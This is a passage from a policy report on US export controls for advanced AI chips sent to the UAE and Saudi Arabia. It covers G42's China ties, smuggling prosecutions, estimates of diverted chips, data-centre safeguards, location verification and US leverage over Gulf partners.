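Company records show some of the business ties. The Wire China reported that Pegasus, an Emirati technology company linked to Xiao and unrelated to the spyware, opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015 and signed an agreement with Huawei two years later. These ties gave G42 opportunities to share American technology, but the committee's public summary did not identify any chip or server that G42 had passed on.

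G42 "categorically" denied connections to the Chinese government or its military industry, according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). The company said partnerships with Chinese companies were normal for an international business, and that its strategy since 2022 had been to avoid them in advanced technology. But G42 had only just promised to remove its Chinese hardware, so the strategy could have covered new deals at most.

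Gallagher welcomed G42's sale of its stakes in Chinese companies that February, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). Two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Michael McCaul, still asked for a classified briefing in July 2024. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party listed their request under G42. Commerce evidently never acted on the Entity List proposal, since BIS gave G42 licence-free access to chips two years later.

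The CIA may have investigated more thoroughly in secret. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2026 that the agency had sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023, under diplomatic cover, to find out whether G42 could be trusted. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* summarises the story. The officer examined G42's leaders, partners and security practices, and later relayed to Emirati officials the changes Washington wanted. The operation reportedly eased American suspicions.

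That is the closest thing to an official clearance, although it too comes from a newspaper, not a published finding. The officer's two roles were also in tension, because he was assessing G42 while helping it meet American demands. The CIA could have been satisfied with the company's conduct from 2023 onwards without establishing what happened in 2022.

### The smuggling prosecutions

Evidence of physical smuggling is much stronger, and the largest case shows how a buyer can pass inspections without having the goods. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with diverting servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company. U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations:

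1. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer, and Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, told executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for their own use.
2. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to Taiwan, and from there to the buyer.
3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.
4. The defendants and the buyer's executives produced false documents to convince the manufacturer's compliance staff that the buyer was the end user.

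The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025.

When the manufacturer's auditors visited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, they recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say these were dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China. That December, before a Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera filmed the broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Prosecutors also say Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

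Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and agreed to provide information and testimony. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia. In a Taiwanese case, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips entered China.

Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation centred on Houston, has produced stronger legal results on a smaller scale. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, with the help of more than $50 million from China. Prosecutors allege that workers for another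 defendant replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. The Justice Department says the chips went to China, Hong Kong and "other destinations", which it does not identify.

Prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 with using a supposed property company, Janford Realtor, to buy chips for China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes two completed exports, totalling 400 Nvidia A100s. Investigators stopped two more exports, which involved ten supercomputers and 50 H200s.

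Several newer cases follow similar routes. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes one against the head of Earthmade Computer, a California reseller that allegedly sent servers to China through Kuala Lumpur. Another alleged scheme used fake buyers in Thailand, but its orders failed. A supplier's compliance checks blocked one order for 750 servers at $170 million, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). Nvidia told CRN that the outcome showed its checks worked (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). They seem to have worked there, but the Super Micro case shows that much larger orders could get past a manufacturer.

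On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment connected to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The defendant, Shuwei Shao, heads a Chinese electronics company and is charged with diverting Nvidia technology to China (CBS News, *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*, 2026). He allegedly conspired with other businessmen (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). Singapore has its own fraud case against three men. Its government said the servers in that case had gone on to Malaysia and that it did not know their final destination (Fortune, 2025).

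| Case | Scale alleged or admitted | Places on the route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion ordered; at least $510 million diverted | Taiwan and an unnamed part of Southeast Asia | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million, including attempts | Hong Kong; other places unnamed | Company and owner pleaded guilty; two more people charged |
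| Florida | 400 chips exported | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged |
| Earthmade | $300 million | Malaysia | Charges announced in October 2026 |
| Thai buyers | Order for 750 servers, not completed | Thailand | Three people charged |
| Megaspeed | Not stated in early reports | Company in Singapore with data centres in Malaysia | One executive charged |
| Singapore fraud case | $390 million in transactions | Singapore and Malaysia | Three people charged |

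No Gulf state appears in the table, and no Gulf consignee appears in the Justice Department's announcements or the press accounts. Court files and BIS penalty records contain many more names than announcements do, so they could still include a Gulf company.

### Why the routes ran through Southeast Asia

The Gulf licence requirement of November 2023 gave smugglers a reason to avoid the region, because naming a false buyer there would have prompted a review. Chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand usually needed no licence until November 2026. In one Los Angeles case, according to EconoTimes, the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore and appeared valid when the goods departed. The Gatekeeper complaint also describes intermediaries claiming that their customers were in countries where no licence was required.

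The Gulf also had fewer chips to divert. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. That is nearly twice the 70,000 that the Commerce Department approved for G42 and Humain, and it did not approve those until November 2025.

The pattern of known cases is therefore good evidence of which routes were easiest, but much weaker evidence that Gulf companies are more honest than Southeast Asian ones. The new licence requirements for Southeast Asia have removed part of the region's advantage for smugglers, who may now look elsewhere.

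### The claim that names the UAE

One public allegation describes chips moving through the Gulf. In January 2025, during a US inquiry into how DeepSeek had obtained its processors, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that investigators had tracked organised smuggling to China out of countries "including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates". The Star's *US probing whether DeepSeek got Nvidia AI chips through Singapore, other countries* (2025) and The Edge Malaysia's *US looking into whether DeepSeek used restricted AI chips* both carried the claim, but they printed the same story from the same source.

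The source gave no company, date or number of chips in the published accounts. The claim still deserves some weight because prosecutions have since supported it for Malaysia and Singapore, but nothing comparable has emerged for the UAE in nearly two years.

David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates who handles such cases, told Gerut that goods typically go from the United States to a third country such as Turkey, the UAE or the Maldives, and then to Russia or China. He expected BIS to station agents in the UAE. But he was describing controlled technology in general, which includes the cheap components that Russia puts in missiles, and he did not cite AI chips.

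### How many chips have reached China?

Two groups have tried to estimate how many chips are smuggled into China by all routes. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of China's computing capacity for training AI.

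The CNAS researchers modelled two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers and send them on. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy large numbers of chips from manufacturers and re-export some of them. The researchers chose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of these cloud companies and the size of their orders, then sampled from those ranges many times to produce a spread of totals. They also found 132 offers of controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

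Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a newer chip counts for more than an older one. The research group's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. The first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing outside China, then adjusted the sum for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the likely number of sellers inside China by how much each might sell. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The estimates are reasonably close but not fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear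 in both sets of reports.

The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%. If investigators have correctly identified 200,000 smuggled chips, the total is 250,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 800,000 at 25% and 2 million at 10%. The available evidence can't establish which rate is right.

Neither group breaks down its estimate by transit country. Epoch AI's list of known cases contains no Gulf company, although it does not give every route. Of the list's total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents, the Super Micro case accounts for roughly 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000, or nearly nine-tenths between them. The Megaspeed figure is less certain, because it is based mainly on a gap of 50,000 between the processors the company imported and those Nvidia later found at its sites. The discovery of a single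 scheme of similar size in Dubai would give the Gulf a large share of the total.

### Rented computing

Epoch AI's estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The documented examples of renting are also in Southeast Asia. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in data centres there. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and used rented Nvidia servers to train a model. Such arrangements were generally legal at the time, so they show demand for foreign computing power but are not, by themselves, evidence of diversion.

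Chinese companies have reportedly looked for capacity in the Middle East as well, but no contract with a Gulf data centre is publicly known. An enquiry is weak evidence of a contract, because a company that needs thousands of chips will ask many suppliers about prices and delivery dates.

The lack of a known contract is not very reassuring either. Smuggling cases become public when prosecutors bring charges, but a legal rental breaks no law, and both the operator and the customer have commercial reasons to keep it quiet. Before November 2026, an ordinary rental in the Gulf could have gone unreported unless the operator's chip licence required it to tell BIS.

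The best lead on diversion through the Gulf is the model humain-m3, whose training location remains undisclosed. If MiniMax used Humain's processors to train it, it would be the first documented case of a Chinese company training a large model on American chips in the Gulf.

### Emirati trading networks

There is better evidence that companies in the UAE move other sensitive goods. In 2026 a press report described a firm in the emirate of Ras al-Khaimah that had supplied Chinese satellite equipment to Iran. The same year, the *Financial Times* reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had acquired a Chinese-built satellite and used it to target American bases, a claim Beijing dismissed as disinformation, according to The New Arab's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*.

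The Ras al-Khaimah case shows that an Emirati intermediary could handle equipment that Washington would have wanted to stop. It is not direct evidence about AI chips, because the goods were Chinese and went to Iran, whereas a diverted Nvidia server would be American-designed and go to China. Middle East Eye notes that Biden officials also singled out the UAE for letting Russia get around sanctions, and FDD points to illicit Iranian banking there.

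These networks would be most useful in the second half of a smuggling operation, once someone has obtained the chips. A trading company can write new invoices, repack goods and find a shipper, but it needs a supplier. That could be an Emirati data centre, which would have to explain the missing machines, or a smuggler who had bought the chips in a country with looser rules. In the second case, the UAE would be one stop on a longer route, and the American exporter's documents might not name any Emirati party.

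### How much does the absence of known cases count?

The absence of a known Gulf case is limited evidence against diversion, because BIS has few resources for finding one. CNAS calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from just three reported deals, more than double the roughly $55 million the bureau spent on enforcement in a year. Congress has since given BIS another $44 million, according to Gerut, and the administration has asked for enough money to double its workforce. The new money includes funding for export control officer posts in Taiwan and Finland.

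An illustration with an invented starting point shows how much difference detection makes. Suppose an observer thought there was a 30% chance that a large smuggling operation had run through the Gulf, and a 25% chance that such an operation would have become public by now. After finding no public case, the observer should lower the first figure only slightly:

(0.3 × 0.75) ÷ (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7) ≈ 0.24

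The chance falls from 30% to 24%. If investigators had an 80% chance of exposing the operation, rather than 25%, the 30% would fall to about 8%. The 25% comes from Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling worldwide, and the true rate for the Gulf could be higher or lower. American officials have watched G42 unusually closely since 2023, so a large theft from its data centres would probably be easier to discover than a few boxes passing through a Dubai warehouse.

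Inspections that find nothing wrong may also be mistaken, since the auditors in the Super Micro case counted more than 2,000 servers that prosecutors say were fake. Rybicki told Gerut that most export investigations take years, so even if someone had begun diverting chips soon after the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain, an indictment might not appear until 2028 or later.

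## Would safeguards in Gulf data centres catch diversion?

Unannounced inspections would probably reveal if a large share of the chips had left a G42 or Humain data centre. They would be much less likely to reveal a Chinese company renting the same chips through a front company, because no chips would be missing. No audit of either operator's safeguards is public, so outsiders have to judge them mostly by what the companies have promised.

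### Who operates the safeguards

BIS sets licence conditions and does end-use checks, in which officials visit a buyer to confirm that it has the goods and is using them as the exporter stated. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the Emirati authorities, according to the Federal Register. Chip sellers and data centre operators do most of the daily work.

| Safeguard | Who operates it | What is public |
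|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions | BIS sets them; the licence holder carries them out | A one-line description |
| End-use checks | BIS | The officer's presence in the UAE; no results from Gulf data centres |
| Customer screening | Chip sellers and data centre operators | The November 2026 rule that requires it |
| Physical security and workload logs | Data centre operators | A summary from G42 |
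| Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement | The two companies | Summaries |
| Compute assurance framework | G42 | A summary of what G42 intends |
| Promise not to host training of Chinese frontier models | Humain | Press reports |
| Fleet Intelligence, a chip-tracking tool | Nvidia and its customers | Company announcements |

Reuters reported in 2024 that the Microsoft–G42 agreement lets Microsoft seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. But Microsoft is also an investor in G42, so it would lose money if it exposed a serious breach.

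G42 described its own framework in more detail in late February 2026 (The National, 2026). It says its advanced American chips will operate inside a "Regulated Technology Environment", with guards, staff screening, continuous logging and separation from other systems. The design draws on the US government standards institute's security controls for federal computer systems. G42 also plans to verify each chip's location and to track computing "token by token" with cryptography, but it has not explained how this would work. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

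The secure environment appears to be further along than the rest. G42's announcement of its chip licence (AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*) describes it as already approved under BIS guidelines. The wider framework was only an "intent to develop and implement" in February, and there is no public confirmation that G42 has finished it.

Licence conditions may matter less for G42 than they did when the Commerce Department approved its first 35,000 chips. The July 2026 rule that gave the company licence-free access sets no such security or reporting requirements, although the two governments may have agreed some privately. The rule keeps the end-use restrictions, which BIS later extended to limit remote access, so G42, like any other operator, apparently needs a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Humain still needs licences for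 the chips themselves, so BIS can attach conditions to each licence.

### Which routes the safeguards cover

The entries below are judgements based on how each safeguard works, since nobody has published test results.

| Safeguard | Resale or transshipment | Chinese company's Gulf subsidiary | Remote access | Software, weights and know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions | Good | Good, if the seller applies for a licence | Depends on limits on customers | Weak |
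| End-use checks | Good if unannounced | Can expose a false buyer | Weak | None |
| Customer screening | Stops some false buyers | Main defence | Main defence | Weak |
| Physical security | Good | None | None | Stops some theft of drives |
| Workload logs | Show machines going silent | None | Good if someone reads them | Can show large transfers |
| Microsoft–G42 agreement | Deters G42 | None | Deters G42 | Deters G42 |
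| G42's framework | Good if finished | None | Uncertain | Some, through staff screening |
| Humain's promise | None | None | Covers frontier training only | None |
| Location verification | Good for chips that respond | None | None | None |

Guards and logs at a data centre in Abu Dhabi cannot stop a Chinese-owned company from buying servers for its own building in Dubai. To prevent that sale, the supplier has to find out who owns the buyer and apply the headquarters rule. Know-how has the weakest protection.

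### How many racks to inspect

At 72 chips to a rack, 35,000 GB300s fill about 486 racks. Suppose someone has removed 5% of the racks, or 24, and an inspector with a full inventory picks 30 places at random and checks whether the right rack is there. The chance that all 30 are in order is:

(462 ÷ 486) × (461 ÷ 485) × … × (433 ÷ 457) ≈ 0.21

The inspector therefore finds at least one gap about 79% of the time. Checking 60 racks raises this to about 96%.

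The chance of detecting a theft depends mainly on the share of racks missing, and the size of the data centre makes little difference. If 5% of the racks were missing from a site with 10,000, a random check of 60 would still find a gap about 95% of the time. Small thefts are hard to find. If only five of the 486 racks were missing, a random check of 60 would find a gap about 48% of the time, and an inspector would have to check about 220 for a 95% chance. Five racks hold 360 chips, more than the 200 or so that could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about 90 days.

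A thief could also take a few chips from each of many racks. An inspector who only counted racks would miss this, so a useful check involves opening some racks and comparing the chips' serial numbers with the manufacturer's records.

### How an operator could defeat the count

The calculation assumes that an inspector can recognise a missing rack. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say, dummy servers fooled the auditors. If a thief replaced all 24 stolen racks with dummies and an inspector recognised a dummy only one time in ten, the chance of discovering the theft by checking 30 racks would fall from 79% to about 14%.

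Inspectors can make dummies much harder to use by asking for the machines to be switched on. A working Nvidia chip can prove its identity by using a secret key to answer a random question, which an empty case cannot do. Inspectors can also check electricity use. At the earlier estimate of about 70 megawatts for 35,000 chips, removing 5% of them would cut the site's maximum demand by about 3.5 megawatts. A full-load test would reveal the drop, but normal variation could hide it on an ordinary day.

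Advance notice helps a dishonest operator even more, because it leaves time to borrow machines or change labels. Borrowed machines could be real and pass every identity test. Moving whole racks is slow, so a few hours' warning would help the operator much less than a few weeks'.

Employees are likely to know about dummies and borrowed racks, and a reward might persuade one to report them. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a whistleblower programme at BIS, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Sen. Warner's office, 2026).

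None of these improvements would reveal a rental. If Humain rented 3,500 chips to a Chinese company, an inspector who checked all 486 racks would find every one in place with the right serial numbers.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location verification lets someone check a chip more often than inspectors can visit. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the leading method. A server in a known location, which is called a landmark server, sends a message to the chip, and the chip answers with proof of its identity. The server measures how long the answer takes. GPS would not work because its signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake.

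No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a landmark in Abu Dhabi queries a chip and receives an answer a thousandth of a second later, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. Shenzhen is about 6,000 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 40 thousandths of a second. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer than it is.

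Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and seldom take a straight path, so the method gives only an approximate location. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Abu Dhabi from Dubai or Shenzhen, but not G42's data centre from a nearby warehouse.

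Early studies suggested that location verification would be cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the US think tank IAPS, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* said that good worldwide coverage would take fewer than 500 landmarks and that Nvidia could prepare existing chips by updating their built-in software.

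CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is more cautious. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and finds that the method would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but has serious shortcomings. One difficulty is that a chip that stops responding might be offline in China, or it might be broken or behind a strict firewall in Riyadh. Someone has to check in person, so CSET recommends combining the signals with physical inspections.

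CSET also wants a single body to track where every chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and an independent organisation to run the landmarks. Nvidia's system does not meet the second condition. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool combines timing with data from the servers and already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also send inspectors to some sites, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

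These checks could be useful, but Nvidia earns money from the customers it will be checking, and it has given no start date. Core42 and Humain rent out Nvidia computing, so the requirement probably covers them. It does not cover American companies' data centres in the Gulf. A preliminary agreement from May 2025 would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 80% going to those companies, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*.

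### The Chip Security Act

The proposed Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July its supporters expected to attach it to the Senate's annual defence bill (Sen. Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the plan on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

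The Act would not necessarily bring location tracking to the Gulf. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists timed signals as one of several options, along with "periodic on-site audits" and certification by an American company that keeps control of its chips. Under that draft, Microsoft could certify its own data centre in Abu Dhabi, but G42 and Humain would need one of the other methods. The committee's March 2026 version still leaves the choice to the Commerce Department and gives it up to a year to impose a requirement.

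*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) objects that the bill's term "periodic" does not mean random. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the inspection arithmetic supports the objection because an operator who knows when auditors are coming can prepare. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations without a change to the bill.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says the company privately told him it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, but its later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account easier to believe.

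### What BIS can check

BIS has very few people for this work. In recent years it has had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and in fiscal year 2023 it carried out a little over 1,500 end-use checks worldwide on goods of every kind. The officer in the UAE watches one of the world's busiest trading hubs, where illicit buyers also look for aircraft parts and electronics. The extra money and planned hiring described earlier will help, but new officers need time to train.

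Counting chips at large data centres would still be manageable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Gulf has 20 large sites, each visit covers 60 racks, and checking a rack takes 15 minutes. Each visit would take 15 hours, or about two working days. Visiting every site four times a year would take 160 days, most of one officer's working year. A second officer could do this and still have some time for other work, especially if Nvidia's tool showed which sites to visit first.

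Checking customers would take much longer. To find out whether a start-up in Dubai is a front for a company in Shanghai, an officer has to examine its owners, its funding and perhaps its staff, and a large cloud provider may have thousands of customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has passed most of this work to the industry. BIS says the November rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate whether anyone in China or another D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. BIS can then examine the operator's records, but only if it has the staff to read them and some reason to choose one company over another.

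### Theft or rental

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that chips would be hard to steal from a huge data centre. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said in June 2025 that the chips come in racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons, though people talked as if smugglers could carry them in a briefcase. He thought it would be easy to check that they were still there.

This argument is persuasive about theft by the operator. G42's share of the preliminary agreement would be 100,000 chips a year. If it secretly sold 5% of its first 35,000, it would gain the price of 1,750 chips but risk losing access to 57 times as many every year. A dishonest employee or contractor would not face the same loss, but would have trouble getting a rack past the guards. A smuggler would do better to buy from small resellers, whom inspectors seldom visit.

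The argument does not apply to rentals. Tech Policy Press points out that a chip in Singapore would have the same location whether it was running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A Gulf operator could also break the rules unknowingly if a customer lied about its owners. This is harder to notice at a large operator, because 1,000 chips are a large order for a small provider but less than 3% of G42's first allotment.

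Before allocating any chips, Nvidia now asks neoclouds who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs, according to Faisal (2026), *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. A front company could appear on such a list under an innocent name, so someone would still have to check who was behind it.

Workload logs could help detect diversion. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and makes them exchange data constantly, whereas chatbot use rises and falls during the day. An operator can see this difference in power use and network traffic without reading a customer's files. If a small property company in Sharjah were training a large model, the operator would have good reason to ask why.

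A Chinese developer might split its order among several front companies to avoid notice. But chips training the same model have to communicate, so the data centre operator would see heavy traffic between supposedly unrelated customers. Splitting would be harder to detect with smaller jobs that run independently, such as testing models or generating training text.

Whether these safeguards would catch diversion depends on who reads the logs. If only G42's staff read them, the US government has to trust the company it is checking. G42 says its framework will include "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean anything from direct log access to an occasional meeting.

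## What leverage does the United States hold over Gulf partners?

The United States can withhold advanced chips, American cloud services and military protection from Gulf governments. Chips have produced the clearest results, because Washington can attach specific demands to export approvals and no other country can supply comparable processors in large numbers. Protection matters more to the monarchies' survival, but US forces need Gulf bases, so a threat to leave over a telecom contract would not be believable. American cloud companies can quickly cut off a single customer, but each cutoff gives other customers a reason to look elsewhere.

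### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the group of close partners. Exporters to A:5 countries can normally use the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception to ship many sensitive goods without individual licences if they meet certification and record-keeping conditions.

Leaving D:4 would also have ended the licence requirement for most AI chips, since BIS enforces it only for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for companies with Chinese or other D:5 parents. The rule therefore keeps the requirement for the UAE by name. Anyone sending controlled chips there still needs a licence unless the ultimate consignee and every end user are on a new approved-entity list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations. The Federal Register text treats recipients very differently:

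| Recipient in the UAE | Controlled chips without a licence? | Other sensitive goods under STA? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | – |
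| State-owned corporations and other companies | No, unless BIS approves them | No, unless BIS approves them | – |

The government's approval does not cover state-owned corporations, which include many of the country's largest companies. Abu Dhabi's national oil company cannot receive controlled chips under that approval, and neither can a ministry's contractor. If G42's own approval lapsed, it could not rely on the government's either. A ministry could still buy chips for itself, but transferring them to G42, which would then be an unapproved user, would require a licence.

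The sentence about MGX appears in the explanatory preamble and, as Morgan Lewis points out, does not authorise anything by itself. MGX still has to apply as others do, and BIS could become less favourable to it without amending a regulation.

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense Department no formal role, although BIS consults it on ordinary licences. That should make decisions faster and probably makes them more political.

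Much of Washington's leverage had rested on a few dozen licensing decisions a year. BIS expected the whole rule to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year and save exporters $950 in paperwork. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* reports that experts consulted by *The Wall Street Journal* thought the change in chip access alone could be worth billions of dollars.

### What G42 must do by April 2027

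The approvals for G42 and Core42 "shall automatically expire" on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. According to the preamble, the two companies will have to apply again if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define "U.S. companies".

It could mean incorporating in Delaware, which takes days and changes little. It could also mean moving the headquarters, which would match the rule's category of "U.S.-headquartered" AI companies, or having majority American ownership. Emirati officials seem to have had ownership in mind, since they indicated that G42 planned to become a company owned primarily by US investors, according to the *Journal*'s sources.

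G42 has taken no public step of that size. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies or setting up a new vehicle in the United States. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* repeats the report and adds that nobody had made a final decision. G42 would not comment. In early December, with four months left, no deal was public.

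Washington's gain depends on which interpretation BIS adopts. American courts could subpoena a Delaware company that Sheikh Tahnoon still controlled, but the same people would run the data centres. An American majority owner could replace the management and would face prosecution in the United States for a deliberate breach. Under American ownership, Abu Dhabi would give up a great deal, because Tahnoon is both G42's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser.

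TNW overstates the security of ownership when it argues that ownership appeals to G42 because it would never need renewing, and that it "converts a licence into a property right". BIS issued this rule with immediate effect and without public consultation, and could remove an American company from the list in the same way.

Missing the deadline would not cut G42 off either. The company could ask for a new approval, with an answer due in 30 days, or apply for ordinary licences as it did before July. The rule would not require it to return chips it already had. The deadline mainly guarantees Washington another negotiation on a known date, while G42 is trying to plan a campus that will take years to build.

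### Saudi Arabia's licences

Saudi Arabia received none of this and remains in Country Group D:4, so Humain still depends on licences, which BIS can delay. Stopping deliveries to Microsoft's UAE subsidiary would require BIS to publish a change, which other governments and investors would notice. Delaying a Saudi application attracts much less attention, so it is an easier form of pressure to use.

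Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to serve as the template if Washington upgrades other Gulf countries. A possible upgrade gives Saudi Arabia another reason to do what American officials want. If Humain broke its promise about Chinese frontier models, it could lose a place on any Saudi list as well as its next licence. Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman have the same incentive, although none has announced purchases on the Saudi or Emirati scale.

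### Control through American cloud companies

When a Gulf customer rents computing from Amazon or Microsoft, the American company owns the chips and can close the customer's account. That takes effect at once, whereas a refusal to sell more chips takes months to hurt a customer. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it, and restored them soon after Nayara went to court. A Gulf ministry or bank that depended on one American cloud could lose service in the same way if Washington imposed sanctions.

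| Arrangement | Who controls the chips | What Washington could do after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud region in the Gulf | The American company | Forbid it to serve a customer; demand data through the courts |
| G42 or Humain data centre in the Gulf | The Gulf company | Refuse more chips; put the company on the Entity List |
| G42 data centre in the United States | G42, under American law | Freeze assets or obtain court orders on the site itself |
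| Gulf government's own servers | The government | Refuse more chips and support |

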